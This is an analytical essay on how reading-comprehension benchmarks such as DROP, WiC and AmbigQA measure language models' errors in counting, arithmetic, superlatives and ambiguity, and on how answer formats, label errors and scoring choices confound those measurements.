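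Faulty gold answers are unlikely to explain low scores on questions with numeric answers. When other people answered the same questions, they agreed more on numbers (a kappa of 0.81) than on dates (0.65) or text spans (0.62).

### What an extractive model could get right

BERT scored 14.5% exact match on questions whose answer was a number and 64.6% on those whose answer was a single stretch of text. Number questions made up 62% of the development set, so they largely determined BERT's overall score.

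BERT could not answer most of the number questions correctly because the passage contained no span that matched the answer. If all the questions without a matching span had numbers as answers, an extractive model could answer at most about 27% of the number questions correctly. If the questions without a matching span also included every question with a date or a multi-part answer, the limit would be about 38%. These figures are rough because they combine shares from the training and development sets. Still, BERT's 14.5% should be compared with a maximum of about 30% rather than 100%.

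### How NAQANet counted and calculated

Dua and colleagues then gave an extractive model called QANet three more ways to answer, and named the result NAQANet. It could copy words from the question, and it could produce numbers in two ways:

- To count, it chose one of the ten numbers from 0 to 9. It based the choice on a single summary of the passage, without listing the items or adding them up.
- To calculate, it gave every number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero. An ordinary program then worked out the sum.

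The boat-race passage contains the numbers 42, 47, 55 and 300. To find how many minutes after the Heron the Gannet finished, NAQANet would need to give 42 a minus, 55 a plus, and the other two a zero:

−42 + 55 = 13

The neural network does no arithmetic here, so a wrong result means that it chose the wrong numbers, the wrong signs or the wrong kind of answer. This makes some errors easy to diagnose. One passage says that the Great Turkish War began in 1683 and lasted 15 years. NAQANet gave the end year as 1668 instead of 1698. It had chosen the right numbers but subtracted 15 rather than adding it.

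In another passage, twenty-five of 150 men were sick, and the question was how many were not. NAQANet answered 145 instead of 125. Since 145 is 150 − 5, the software that extracts the numbers may have read "Twenty-five" as 5. Both errors would lower the arithmetic score even though neither is a mistake in calculation.

We can also use the 100 sampled errors to estimate NAQANet's accuracy on counting. It got about 54% of the development questions wrong, and 30% of the sampled errors involved counting, so counting questions that it got wrong would make up about 16% of all questions. Only 16.5% of the 350 questions tagged by hand involved counting, so NAQANet seems to have got almost all counting questions wrong. With samples this small, its accuracy on them could still have been as high as 40%.

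### Separating the answer format from reading

On the development set, QANet had an F1 of 30.4. Adding only the counting output raised this to 33.9, and adding only the arithmetic output raised it to 45.7. With all three outputs, the score was 49.2. The new outputs also let the model train on questions that extractive models had to skip, so some of the gain may come from better reading.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning*, made it easier to separate the two. They built a baseline, NABERT, by combining NAQANet's output types with BERT, a better reading model than QANet. They then extended NABERT into MTMSN, which later did very badly on the DROP contrast sets. The table shows exact match on the development set for the larger versions of NABERT and MTMSN.

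| Gold answer | Share of questions | BERT | NAQANet | NABERT | MTMSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 61.9% | 14.5 | 44.0 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| Single stretch of text | 31.7% | 64.6 | 58.2 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| Several stretches | 4.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.1 |
| Date | 1.6% | 38.7 | 28.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| All questions | 100% | 30.1 | 46.2 | 64.6 | 76.7 |

Single-span answers serve as a rough control because all four models could output them. NAQANet scored lower than BERT on these, so it was probably worse at reading comprehension, yet it scored three times as high on numbers. NABERT scored 11 points higher than BERT on single spans and 49 points higher on numbers. If better reading comprehension raised both scores equally, the other 38 points came from the new types of output and the training in using them.

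The format accounts for most of the original weakness on numbers. The smaller version of NABERT scored 55.8% overall, 26 points more than the plain BERT model. Dua and colleagues list that model as the larger version of BERT, but Hu and colleagues list it as the smaller one. MTMSN scored higher on numbers than on single stretches of text.

A correct number doesn't show that a model reasoned correctly. DROP gives only the gold answer, so training rewards any method that produces it. For example, if the Heron finished at 42 minutes and the Plover at 47, a model can find the 5-minute difference by subtracting 42 from 47, but it can also get the answer by choosing 5 from the list of possible counts.

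Such accidental matches seem to be common. In the training data, a stretch of text or a sum of up to three signed numbers matches the gold answer for 91.7% of questions. Also allowing counts raises this to only 94.4%, although about 16.5% of questions require counting. Some of these counting questions have names as answers, but the answers to many of the others must match an unrelated sum or a number that happens to be in the passage. A model trained on these matches may learn to add or subtract when it should count.

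### When "negation" means subtracting from 100

Much of MTMSN's advantage over NABERT comes from an output that Hu and colleagues call "negation". The model picks a number from the passage and subtracts it from 100. For example, a passage says that 22.5% of people were German, and the question is what percentage were not. NABERT's arithmetic output can't calculate 100 − 22.5, because it can use only numbers in the passage and 100 is not one of them. Removing the negation output lowered MTMSN's F1 from 80.5 to 70.9.

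MTMSN used its negation output for 11.5% of the development questions and answered 96.3% of those correctly. This accuracy is weak evidence that the model understood negation, because a question counted as negation in training whenever 100 minus some number in the passage equalled the gold answer, regardless of the question's wording.

One question asks what percentage of the economically active population was employed, when the passage gives 6.6% as unemployed. The answer requires subtracting 6.6% from 100%, although the question contains no "not". Another asks how many people in Northern Cyprus "were not born in the UK", which requires subtracting 2,482 from 256,644. Hu and colleagues list MTMSN's wrong answer to the second question as an arithmetic error.

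### Four steps, and how small errors add up

Today's generative models don't have the format problem, but they can still make a mistake at any step of counting, for example when answering "How many boats did not carry a radio?"

1. Find the items. Four boats set off.
2. Merge duplicates. The passage mentions the Tern four times, but it is one boat.
3. Filter. The Heron and the Tern carried radios, so they don't count.
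4. Add up what is left. The answer is 2.

Even a low error rate matters if there are many items. If a model mishandles each item independently with probability *m*, the chance that it handles all *n* items correctly is (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

| Chance of mishandling an item | 5 items | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 1% |

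If finding, merging and filtering each have an error rate of 1% per item, the chance of handling all 20 items correctly is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The final count will be right slightly more often, because a missed item and a duplicate can cancel out.

A model that handles 99% of the items correctly can still score low on long counts. DROP hardly tests long counts, since only a fifth of its questions draw on three or more parts of the passage. Exact match also gives an answer of 99 no more credit than an answer of 12 when the correct answer is 100.

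*UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of errors as well as exact accuracy. Its text portion has 5,888 counting questions about documents such as computer code, scientific papers and news. Some ask for a count of every occurrence of a word, some require filtering or merging duplicates, and others add explicit rules. The most accurate of the 22 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the exact number 63.3% of the time, came within 10% on 72.8% of questions, and came within 20% on 76.1%. This tolerance doesn't help much with small counts. The median correct answer is 4, so an answer of 3 or 5 would be off by 25%.

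The average error is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 56.4 on average when a question had explicit rules, compared with 10.6 when it required only filtering or merging. Rong and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. But a model can make larger errors when the correct count is larger. On the benchmark's image questions, those with explicit rules had the smallest errors, which the researchers attribute largely to small counts. Comparing questions with similar correct counts would remove this confound.

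### Counting words in a paragraph

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test. They gave models a Wikipedia paragraph and a list of words, and asked how often each word occurred. The models only had to find the words and keep a separate count for each, without deciding what counted as an item or merging different names for the same thing.

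The table shows the percentage of 20 tasks that each model solved. A task counted as solved if at least one of five attempts was fully correct. Of these models, o1 and DeepSeek R1 used thinking.

| Words to count | Minimum paragraph length | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 words | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | 150 words | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 65 |
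| 3 | 50 words | 100 | 90 | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 150 words | 95 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| 6 | 50 words | 100 | 95 | 75 | 80 | 45 |
| 6 | 150 words | 95 | 35 | 30 | 40 | 5 |

Each row has only 20 tasks, so differences of 10 or 20 points may be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Most of the models could count one word in a short paragraph, and got worse as the paragraphs and lists grew. o1 failed later than the others, with accuracy below 40% once it had to count three or more words in paragraphs of at least 2,000 words.

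One would expect this pattern if small errors add up, and Malek and colleagues give that as one explanation. They also suggest that models have trouble keeping several counts at once.

When the models had to count a single letter instead, o1 still solved every task, but none of the other models solved more than 30%. Language models receive text as tokens, which are often whole words, rather than as individual letters. Because this difficulty comes from the input, a low score on letters is poor evidence of how well a model counts objects such as boats.

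### What thinking changes

*Large Decision Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared the same models with and without thinking. Without thinking, a model had to choose immediately from a list of possible answers. Three sets of questions required exact computation with dates or amounts. One task was to find a filing deadline by excluding the day of service, adding three days for the post, and moving past a weekend and Christmas.

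On these three sets, direct answers were right 56% to 66% of the time, and answers after thinking were right 98% to 100% of the time. The models had 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, and the larger ones were no better at answering directly. The wrong direct answers were usually close, such as a deadline one day off or a price off by a few dollars. The models had apparently identified the right calculation, at least roughly, but could not carry out all the steps at once.

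A breakdown for Gemma-4-31B shows that thinking did not help equally with everything.

| Kind of question | Number | Direct answer | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and numbers | 161 | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Reading comprehension and paraphrase | 1,204 | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| NLI and fact verification | 954 | 80.8% | 76.7% |

Thinking corrected 62 answers on dates and numbers and made no correct answers wrong. On natural language inference (NLI) and fact verification, it introduced more errors than it corrected, partly because the model took hedged statements too literally.

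The near-perfect scores may slightly overstate the models' ability. A language model wrote the computation questions, and the researchers kept only those where a second language model independently reached the same answer. This filter would have removed many questions that were ambiguous or too hard for language models.

Older and smaller models show the same effect on DROP itself. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B with and without an instruction to reason before answering. Reasoning raised its F1 on DROP from 62.7 to 74.9 and its accuracy on an object-counting task from 40.4% to 73.2%. Its accuracy on a word-sorting task barely changed (53.6% and 52.8%). Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

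Thinking probably helps because the model can write down a partial result and continue from there. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) showed models a series of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two letters had occurred more often. In the reasoning examples the study examined, the models seemed to keep explicit running counts.

### Is the count already inside the model?

A model that gives the wrong number may still represent the right one internally. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, looked for it in models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters, using artificial paragraphs about animals and questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" In one setup, Qwen3-8B answered only 7.2% of the questions correctly, but a linear formula applied to the model's internal activity recovered the count almost perfectly.

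Garcia concludes that the model represents the count but can't convert it into the right digit. A small adjustment to the model's attention raised its accuracy to 83.1%.

However, the formula used the model's activity averaged over the words for the animals being counted, so the first step, finding the items, was already done. The model's own accuracy also ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% depending on the prompt and the permitted answer length, so 7.2% is not a stable measure of how well it counts. On DROP, the benefit was only about 8 points, so difficulty in expressing a count explains few of the errors on real passages, though it may explain many on paragraphs about cats.

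Models can make arithmetic errors even without a passage to read. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B was almost always right on addition but only about 57% right on subtraction. This weakness may have little effect on DROP, even though subtraction is its most common operation. A score slightly above 50% is what one would expect from a model that drops the minus sign when the result is negative, and reading questions rarely have negative answers.

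### Where scores stand now

Developers still report DROP scores, mostly for small models or models without instruction training. In *Think Twice* (2026), small open models of this kind score between about 30 and 72. *TuringLLM* (2026) reports exact match on a subset of 6,114 questions, without giving the model any worked examples, so its scores can't be compared with F1 scores on the full set. Both reports give only one DROP score per model, so neither shows whether counting is harder than subtraction.

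Leading models make few errors on DROP to break down by type. On Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned sample, the leading models of early 2025 missed about seven questions on average. Dividing these among subtraction, addition, counting and sorting would leave one or two errors in each category.

With thinking on, the remaining failures are mainly in long counts. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested models on counting up to 20 items in passages of different lengths. In one comparison on 1,000-token passages, GLM's 9-billion-parameter model was right in 20% of trials, and its thinking counterpart was right in all of them. Accuracy with thinking still fell as the passages got longer, because the model had to find each item before counting it.

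Thinking also helped less on the varied documents in *UNICBench* than on short calculations. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the exact count 40.1% of the time without thinking and 47.3% with it. GPT-5 scored 36.2%, but Rong and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so this is close to what it would score by answering directly. These models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

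For some long counts, a model could avoid the problem by writing a short program, much as NAQANet left its sums to ordinary software. A program can find every occurrence of a word in a 2,000-word text. But in the boat-race passage, it would count the Tern four times unless the model first recognised that all four mentions refer to the same boat.

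## Superlatives and comparisons

To answer a question with a superlative, a reader has to know which things to compare, and the question often leaves that out. Here is an invented report of an American football game:

> Reed threw touchdown passes of 12 and 31 yards in the first half. Cole replied with one of 44 yards in the third quarter, and Reed added one of 38 yards in the fourth. Reed's 68-yard touchdown pass in September is still the longest of the season.

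The answer to "How long was the longest touchdown pass?" depends on the set of passes.

| Passes compared | Longest |
|---|---|
| All passes in the first half | 31 yards |
| Reed's passes in this game | 38 yards |
| All passes in this game | 44 yards |
| All passes this season | 68 yards |

Most readers would answer 44 yards, because the report is about one game. A system that answers 68 may have compared numbers correctly but used the wrong set. A developer who saw only a low score on superlatives might train the system to compare numbers, which it may already be able to do.

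### What a superlative leaves unsaid

Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Superlatives in Context*, describe the meaning of a superlative mainly in terms of four parts:

- the target, which is the thing that the superlative picks out
- the comparison set, which contains the target and everything it competes with
- the property, such as length or price
- the orientation, which is towards the highest or the lowest value

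They also record a rank, for phrases such as "the second biggest port".

In "Nemo is the smallest fish in the aquarium", all four parts are easy to find, but often at least one is missing. If Tom goes fishing with his friends and catches the largest fish, the comparison set is the fish the group caught, not every fish in the lake. "John put the tallest plant on the table" has two readings. The absolute reading is that John's plant was the tallest one around. The relative reading is that it was taller than the plants other people put on the table. A superlative can also compare a thing with itself, as in "Bob is hungriest at noon".

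Pyatkin and colleagues built SuperSem, a dataset of 3,146 annotated superlatives from Wikipedia, product reviews, dialogues, novels and news. Of these, 42% depend on something that is implied or lies outside the sentence. In about a third, an event such as buying or playing limits the comparison set.

SuperSem also shows that searching for word forms would be a poor way to tag superlatives. A program found 4,465 candidates with the grammatical form of a superlative, and annotators rejected 1,319 of them (30%). Many of those rejected were expressions such as "at least", or "most" meaning "the majority of". The program would also miss "the main reason", which has the meaning of a superlative but not the form.

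### Finding the comparison set

The researchers trained T5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to fill in each part. The table shows how often its answer exactly matched the annotation. For comparison, the second column shows how often an expert who re-annotated 30 examples gave exactly the same answer as the first annotator.

| Part | Agreement between people | T5, one sentence | T5, with surrounding text |
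|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 40% | 24% | 29% |
| Comparison set | 33% | 25% | 31% |
| Property | 77% | 72% | 70% |
| Orientation | 100% | 92% | 87% |

T5 scored 31% on comparison sets, but people matched each other only 33% of the time, so the score does not by itself show a serious weakness. Exact match penalises harmless differences, such as whether an annotator included "the", so neither figure measures how often people or the model misunderstood a sentence. Including the surrounding text raised scores by 5 or 6 points for the target and the comparison set but did not help with the property or the orientation. This fits the idea that context mainly helps identify what is being compared, although gains of this size on a few hundred examples could be due to chance.

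GPT-4 could answer in ordinary language, and people judged its answers. Given a single sentence, it identified the target 89.0% of the time and the comparison set 77.9% of the time. For 16% of the sentences, it either found no comparison or described a different one. When parts of the superlative were implicit, it identified the comparison set 69.7% of the time given one sentence and 62.9% of the time given the whole paragraph.

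Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that restrictions from the wider text make superlatives harder. But the standard may also have been stricter for paragraphs, since a full answer had to include more restrictions. In one book review, the writer loves Mona the most of all the characters except the main ones. The researchers faulted GPT-4 for writing that the comparison was with all other characters and for not naming the book. A reader who made both mistakes could still answer "Mona" to a question about the writer's favourite minor character. The scores therefore don't predict how often GPT-4 would have failed reading-comprehension questions, and they come from versions of the model now more than two years old.

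### Which kicker kicked the most field goals?

A superlative question can also require several steps before the comparison. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, defined 13 basic operations and had crowdworkers break 83,978 questions into sequences of them. One of their examples, about the keyword that occurs in the most papers, has the same structure as the question about kickers in DROP. Suppose that the passage is as follows:

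> Doyle kicked field goals from 22, 25 and 31 yards. Marsh made two, from 38 and 40 yards, and missed two more. Pratt's only field goal, from 54 yards, won the game.

1. Find the field goals. There are six.
2. Group them by kicker.
3. Count each group. Doyle has 3, Marsh 2 and Pratt 1.
4. Take the maximum and return the kicker it belongs to, Doyle.

The answer is the kicker with the most field goals, or arg max *n*(*k*), where *n*(*k*) is the number of field goals by kicker *k*. The largest value, 3, would be the answer to how many field goals that kicker made.

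| Faulty step | What goes wrong | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The system includes Marsh's two misses | Marsh |
| Group | It puts all the kicks together and counts them | 6 |
| Count | It counts Doyle's list of three kicks as one | Marsh |
| Take the maximum | It takes the minimum instead | Pratt |
| Take the maximum | It compares distances instead of counts | Pratt |
| Return the kicker | It returns the count | 3 |

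Some wrong answers have one clear cause, but "Marsh" and "Pratt" could each have two. "Who kicked the longest field goal?" would be a simpler question because the passage gives every distance and the reader doesn't have to count, but both questions would get the same superlative tag.

A superlative question can also be easier than the counting it involves. Suppose Doyle had kicked ten field goals and Marsh five, and a system misses each one with a probability of 5%. It would count Doyle's correctly only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. But it would have to miss at least five of Doyle's ten for Marsh to tie, so it would name Doyle more than 99.9% of the time. With the original three against two, missing one field goal can produce a tie. A score on superlatives therefore depends on how close the top counts are in the benchmark's questions.

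### Recent evidence on superlatives and maxima

Few tests focus on superlatives, partly because suitable questions are rare. *Hint-Augmented Re-ranking* (2025), a study of product search, notes that the standard TREC collections contain fewer than 500 superlative queries.

The largest recent comparison gives no sign that superlatives are especially difficult. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, tested GPT-4o on 369,837 questions from 13 benchmarks. They paraphrased each question six times and grouped the questions by how many of the six answers were wrong. They used a form of logistic regression to estimate how 17 linguistic features and several measures of length and structure related to errors.

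The odds of falling into a worse group were 10% lower for questions with a superlative. They were 36% higher for questions with a negation and 138% higher for questions that lacked specific details. The regression may understate the effect of superlatives, because a superlative with an unclear comparison set could also count as lacking detail. But without adjusting for other features, superlatives still had almost no correlation with errors (−0.012).

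This result covers more than reading comprehension, since many of the questions test general knowledge and have no passage. In addition, a language model tagged questions for superlatives based on whether they contained one, so "Which of these best describes a mammal?" would probably get the tag, although a reader doesn't have to rank anything to answer it.

Questions that require finding all the candidates seem to be harder. In *Beyond Chains* (2025), a system using a database of facts correctly answered 63.4% of questions overall, 41.0% of those with superlatives and 30.0% of those with comparatives. In one comparative question, a method that followed a single chain of facts kept Italy as a candidate but dropped Lazio and the Province of Rome, so it could no longer compare all three. The score on superlatives was not very stable, however. It fell to 35.9% when the model received the facts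 in database form instead of as sentences, while the overall score rose to 66.8%.

When the question names both candidates, even small models can do well. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) examined questions that require looking up a fact about each of two things and comparing them, such as whether the owner of the Heron is older than the owner of the Plover. All the models, including some with 7 or 8 billion parameters, got every reasoning step right in 94% to 100% of cases. The researchers suspect that familiar patterns in the wording helped. The two studies also used different questions and systems, so the difference between their results can't be attributed solely to whether the question names the candidates.

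Long texts make a maximum harder to find. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) gave models long lists of short texts and asked, among other things, which category was the most common. The steps are the same as for the kickers, except that the model must also categorise each text. Most models scored below 50% on the whole benchmark with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The models could categorise individual texts easily, so the researchers attribute the low scores to difficulty in finding and combining the relevant items.

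### Knowing the numbers but choosing wrongly

Models can also fail at the comparison itself. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The models answered from memory rather than from a passage, but putting the two sets of answers side by side shows whether an error comes from the numbers or from the comparison.

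Comparing the models' own numbers usually gave the right answer more often than asking the models to choose directly. To find out what else influenced the choices, the researchers selected pairs in which name order, the fame of the two items and the accuracy of the model's numbers varied independently. Name order was the misleading cue with the largest effect. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured.

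Among models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones relied more on their own numbers when making comparisons. Thinking improved the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 points, but they still sometimes contradicted their own numbers. This suggests that comparison is a separate source of error, at least for these fairly small models.

Comparatives can cause errors even without numbers. "Taro is heavier than Hanako" doesn't entail that Taro is heavy, since both may be light. Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, found that models often accepted this inference in Japanese, possibly because the two sentences share so many words. GPT-4o also struggled with a Japanese construction that does imply Hanako is heavy, answering correctly only 4.9% of the time even after seeing a solved example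 of the same kind. Its accuracy rose to 23.0% when the examples included logical translations of the sentences.

### Naming the first event when asked for the second

After removing faulty questions from DROP, Vendrow and colleagues found a failure of this last step among the remaining errors. The question was "What happened second: Russians blocked Azov or Treaty of Constantinople?" The treaty came second, but nine models, including DeepSeek-R1, which used thinking, answered with the blockade. Most of the nine correctly wrote that the blockade happened first but still gave it as the answer.

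To see whether this was a pattern, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 paragraphs about historical topics and choose from each two events whose order was clear. They asked models about each pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 100 questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small were wrong on more than 85% of them. Many other models were wrong on at least 25%, though some had no difficulty. By comparison, the median error rate on the cleaned DROP questions was below 3%.

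Guessing would be wrong only half the time, so the three worst models must usually have worked out the order of the events. They failed to return the event at the requested rank. This resembles the errors on negated questions, where models often repeated the answer to the original question.

Vendrow and colleagues describe the pattern but don't explain it. The models may have seen many more questions about which event came first than about which came second. They may also have misread "second", which is ambiguous in a paragraph with several events. If the earlier of the two named events was the second in the whole paragraph, a reader could defend choosing it. But in the published responses to the Azov question, the models compare only the two named events, so ambiguity doesn't explain those errors. Replacing "second" with "later" would show whether the word itself causes the problem. The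 models date from January 2025 or before, so their results are weak evidence of whether current models make the same mistake.

### A compound with one weak joint

On this evidence, superlatives mostly combine other difficulties. The reader has to work out the comparison set, find its members, obtain a value for each and select one. Context and reference cause trouble at the first step, and counting often does at the third. Only selection is specific to superlatives and comparisons. Some 2025 models clearly failed at it, but Watson's team found that superlatives were not generally harder even for the older GPT-4o.

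A developer could test the steps separately by asking several questions about the same passage:

- How many field goals did each kicker make?
- Who made more, Doyle or Marsh?
- Which kicker made the most?
- Which kicker made the fewest?

A system that gets the counts wrong makes its error before the comparison. If it gets the counts right but names the wrong kicker, the error is in the selection. If it fails only on "fewest", it probably has trouble with the direction of the comparison. A single score for superlatives would combine all three kinds of error.

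## Lexical ambiguity

Benchmark authors use the word "ambiguity" for three different things:

- An ambiguous word has several senses, and the context selects one. In the boat-race passage, the Tern hit the bank of the river, while the bank in Church Lane lent its owner money.
- An ambiguous sentence has several readings, and the context may leave more than one of them open. "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can break the news of an accident or express a worry that one has happened.
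- An ambiguous question has several defensible answers. The first Harry Potter film had its premiere in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so either date could answer the question of when it came out.

A system that answers that the Tern hit the bank in Church Lane has misread the passage, which rules that answer out. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence of misreading when the sentence or question remains ambiguous. Taking "I'm afraid" as an expression of worry is a normal way to understand the sentence. A system that answers "16 November" is right about the film, but scores zero if the only gold answer is "4 November". A low score on a subset that mixes all three kinds of item therefore doesn't measure how often the system misread anything.

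### Words with several senses

In *WiC* (2018), Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados introduced Word in Context, a widely used test of word senses. A system gets two sentences that share a noun or verb and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bed" has different meanings in a sentence about trash on a river bed and one about a glass of water next to a bed. The shared word has the same meaning in half of the 1,400 test pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. People averaged 80.0%, and the best model of the time, a version of BERT, scored 65.5%.

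The sentences are usage examples from WordNet and two similar resources, and a pair counts as "same" if the resource lists both examples under one sense. Such resources often separate senses that readers don't. For example, WordNet has more than 40 senses for the verb "run". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore removed pairs whose senses were closely related. On a sample of 100 removed pairs, people agreed with the label only 57% of the time.

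Some doubtful pairs remained in the benchmark. Tedeschi and colleagues showed six pairs to 25 people at a language technology conference, and the majority disagreed with the benchmark's label on three. In one of these three, the benchmark labels "line" as having the same meaning in "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" and "A dedicated line". The researchers also list all three among the pairs they consider wrong or ambiguous, so the experiment doesn't show how common such pairs are.

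Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, tested whether models fail at this task because they aren't told how finely to distinguish senses. They gave six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters new pairs in the same format. Some pairs involved clearly different senses, such as those of "bank", and others involved WordNet's fine distinctions. When the models explained their reasoning before answering, a list of the possible senses raised average accuracy from 78.5% to 84.9% on the clear senses and from 66.8% to 71.4% on the fine ones. The list also defines the senses, so some of the gain may come from the definitions rather than from knowing how finely to distinguish senses.

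The researchers then had people examine a sample of the models' errors.

| Annotators' judgement | Clear senses | Fine senses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer was correct | 39 | 76 |
| It misidentified the sense in at least one sentence | 54 | 19 |
| It identified both senses but gave the wrong answer | 21 | 33 |
| Other or undecided | 6 | 12 |
| Errors examined | 120 | 140 |

Only 14% of the supposed errors on fine senses involved a misidentified sense, compared with 45% on clear senses. The annotators labelled each pair before seeing the model's response, but a fluent explanation may still have persuaded some of them that the model was right. When models divided senses differently from people, they usually divided them too finely.

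Leading models now do very well when they can choose from a list of senses. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, used a standard set of about 4,900 words in context. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 labels that most versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed. As a result, 211 labels were corrected, and 56 items were removed for which no two lexicographers supported the same sense. One old label defined "week", in "the past week", as seven days starting on a Sunday rather than any seven days.

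The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4% against the original labels, 91.8% after an earlier team's corrections and 95.6% after the new ones, so correcting the labels cut the measured error rate by 70%. Because the lexicographers saw only labels that GPT-5.5 disputed, the corrections could favour that model. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after those labels were selected, gained 3.3 points from the new corrections, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8.

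When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, the three leading models scored 98.6% or 98.7%. The merged senses come from Glite, the dictionary company where most of the researchers work. Three public groupings also raised accuracy on the hardest items, though by less. According to *Inspicio* (2026), even the strongest systems make mistakes on rare or subtle senses, but it mostly summarises studies of models from the time of GPT-4o or earlier.

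### Sentences with several readings

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 natural language inference examples. Each example has a label for every plausible reading, and about 35% have more than one label. For each reading of an ambiguous example, linguistics students or the researchers wrote a rewording that allows only that reading. In a sample of 100 ambiguous examples, only about a fifth were lexically ambiguous. In the largest group, about 45%, the ambiguity was in what a speaker would imply by the sentence.

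AmbiEnt provides good evidence that ambiguity causes disagreement among annotators. Nine people each gave the usual single label to every ambiguous example in a sample. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was only 0.12, compared with 0.67 on the reworded examples.

In the example about the cat, the second statement is "The cat was not hit by a car". Seven people said the original sentence left this statement open, and two said the sentence contradicted it. When the sentence began "I'm worried", all nine said it left the statement open. When it began "I'm sorry to share that", all nine saw a contradiction.

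Models from 2023 did badly on AmbiEnt. When GPT-4 had to write and label the rewordings, people judged it correct on 32% of examples, compared with about 90% for the dataset's own rewordings. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it also contradicted itself, agreeing that the sentence could mean either one, but also that it could *only* mean the first and could *only* mean the second. These scores are now dated, and they never directly measured reading comprehension, since a reader can answer most questions about a passage with only the most likely reading.

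### Questions with several answers

*AmbigQA* (Min et al., 2020) studied 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question and reworded the question to fit each answer. More than half of the development and test questions had several answers.

The ambiguity seldom came from word senses. In a sample of 100 questions, 39% left it unclear which event the question referred to, such as a film's premiere or its release. Another 27% left a property unclear, such as whether the number of episodes in a series includes a special, and 23% were unclear about which person or thing the question referred to. None of the six categories of ambiguity is for words with several senses.

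A single gold answer can make such a subset look very hard. In the development set, 49% of questions had one answer, 23% had two, 14% had three and 13% had four or more. Suppose that a benchmark picked one valid answer to each question at random as the gold answer, and that a system always gave a valid answer, also at random. If "four or more" counts as four, the system would score

0.49 + 0.23/2 + 0.14/3 + 0.13/4 ≈ 68%

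A system that made no mistakes would score 100% on the questions with one answer and about 39% on those with more than one. Real systems lose less, because they tend to favour the same well-known answer as the annotators.

AmbigQA doesn't supply passages, but a question can have several possible answers even when there is a passage. Schlegel and colleagues judged 34% of the gold answers they sampled from MS MARCO and 32% of those from NewsQA to be debatable. In about half of the MS MARCO cases, the annotator had arbitrarily picked one of several possible answers. In one of their examples, the question is what Angelina Jolie said. The passage reports several of her remarks about Haiti, but the gold answer is only that she feels passionate about the country.

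*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. When the models also received relevant Wikipedia passages, they averaged 67% on unambiguous questions and 55% on ambiguous ones. This gap is not good evidence of misreading, because having several valid answers should make a question easier if any of them earned full credit. The lower score must therefore come from the scoring or from some other difference between the two groups of questions.

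The models rarely asked what the user meant. In most cases they gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. When Su and Cardie asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But many also labelled a large share of the unambiguous questions as ambiguous, so part of this success came from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. All ten models are well over a year old, the newest being GPT-4.1, so current models may behave differently.

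### How the scoring changes the result

Benchmark authors can remove ambiguous items, accept several gold answers, or compare a system with the range of answers that people give. If a system answers the question about the Harry Potter film with only "16 November 2001", its score depends on which of these methods the benchmark uses.

| Treatment of the question | Score |
|---|---|
| The only gold answer is 4 November | 0 |
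| The only gold answer is 16 November | 1 |
| Either date counts as correct | 1 |
| The system should give both dates, scored by F1 | 0.67 |
| The score is the share of people who gave the same answer, here assumed to be 70% | 0.70 |
| The authors remove the question | none |

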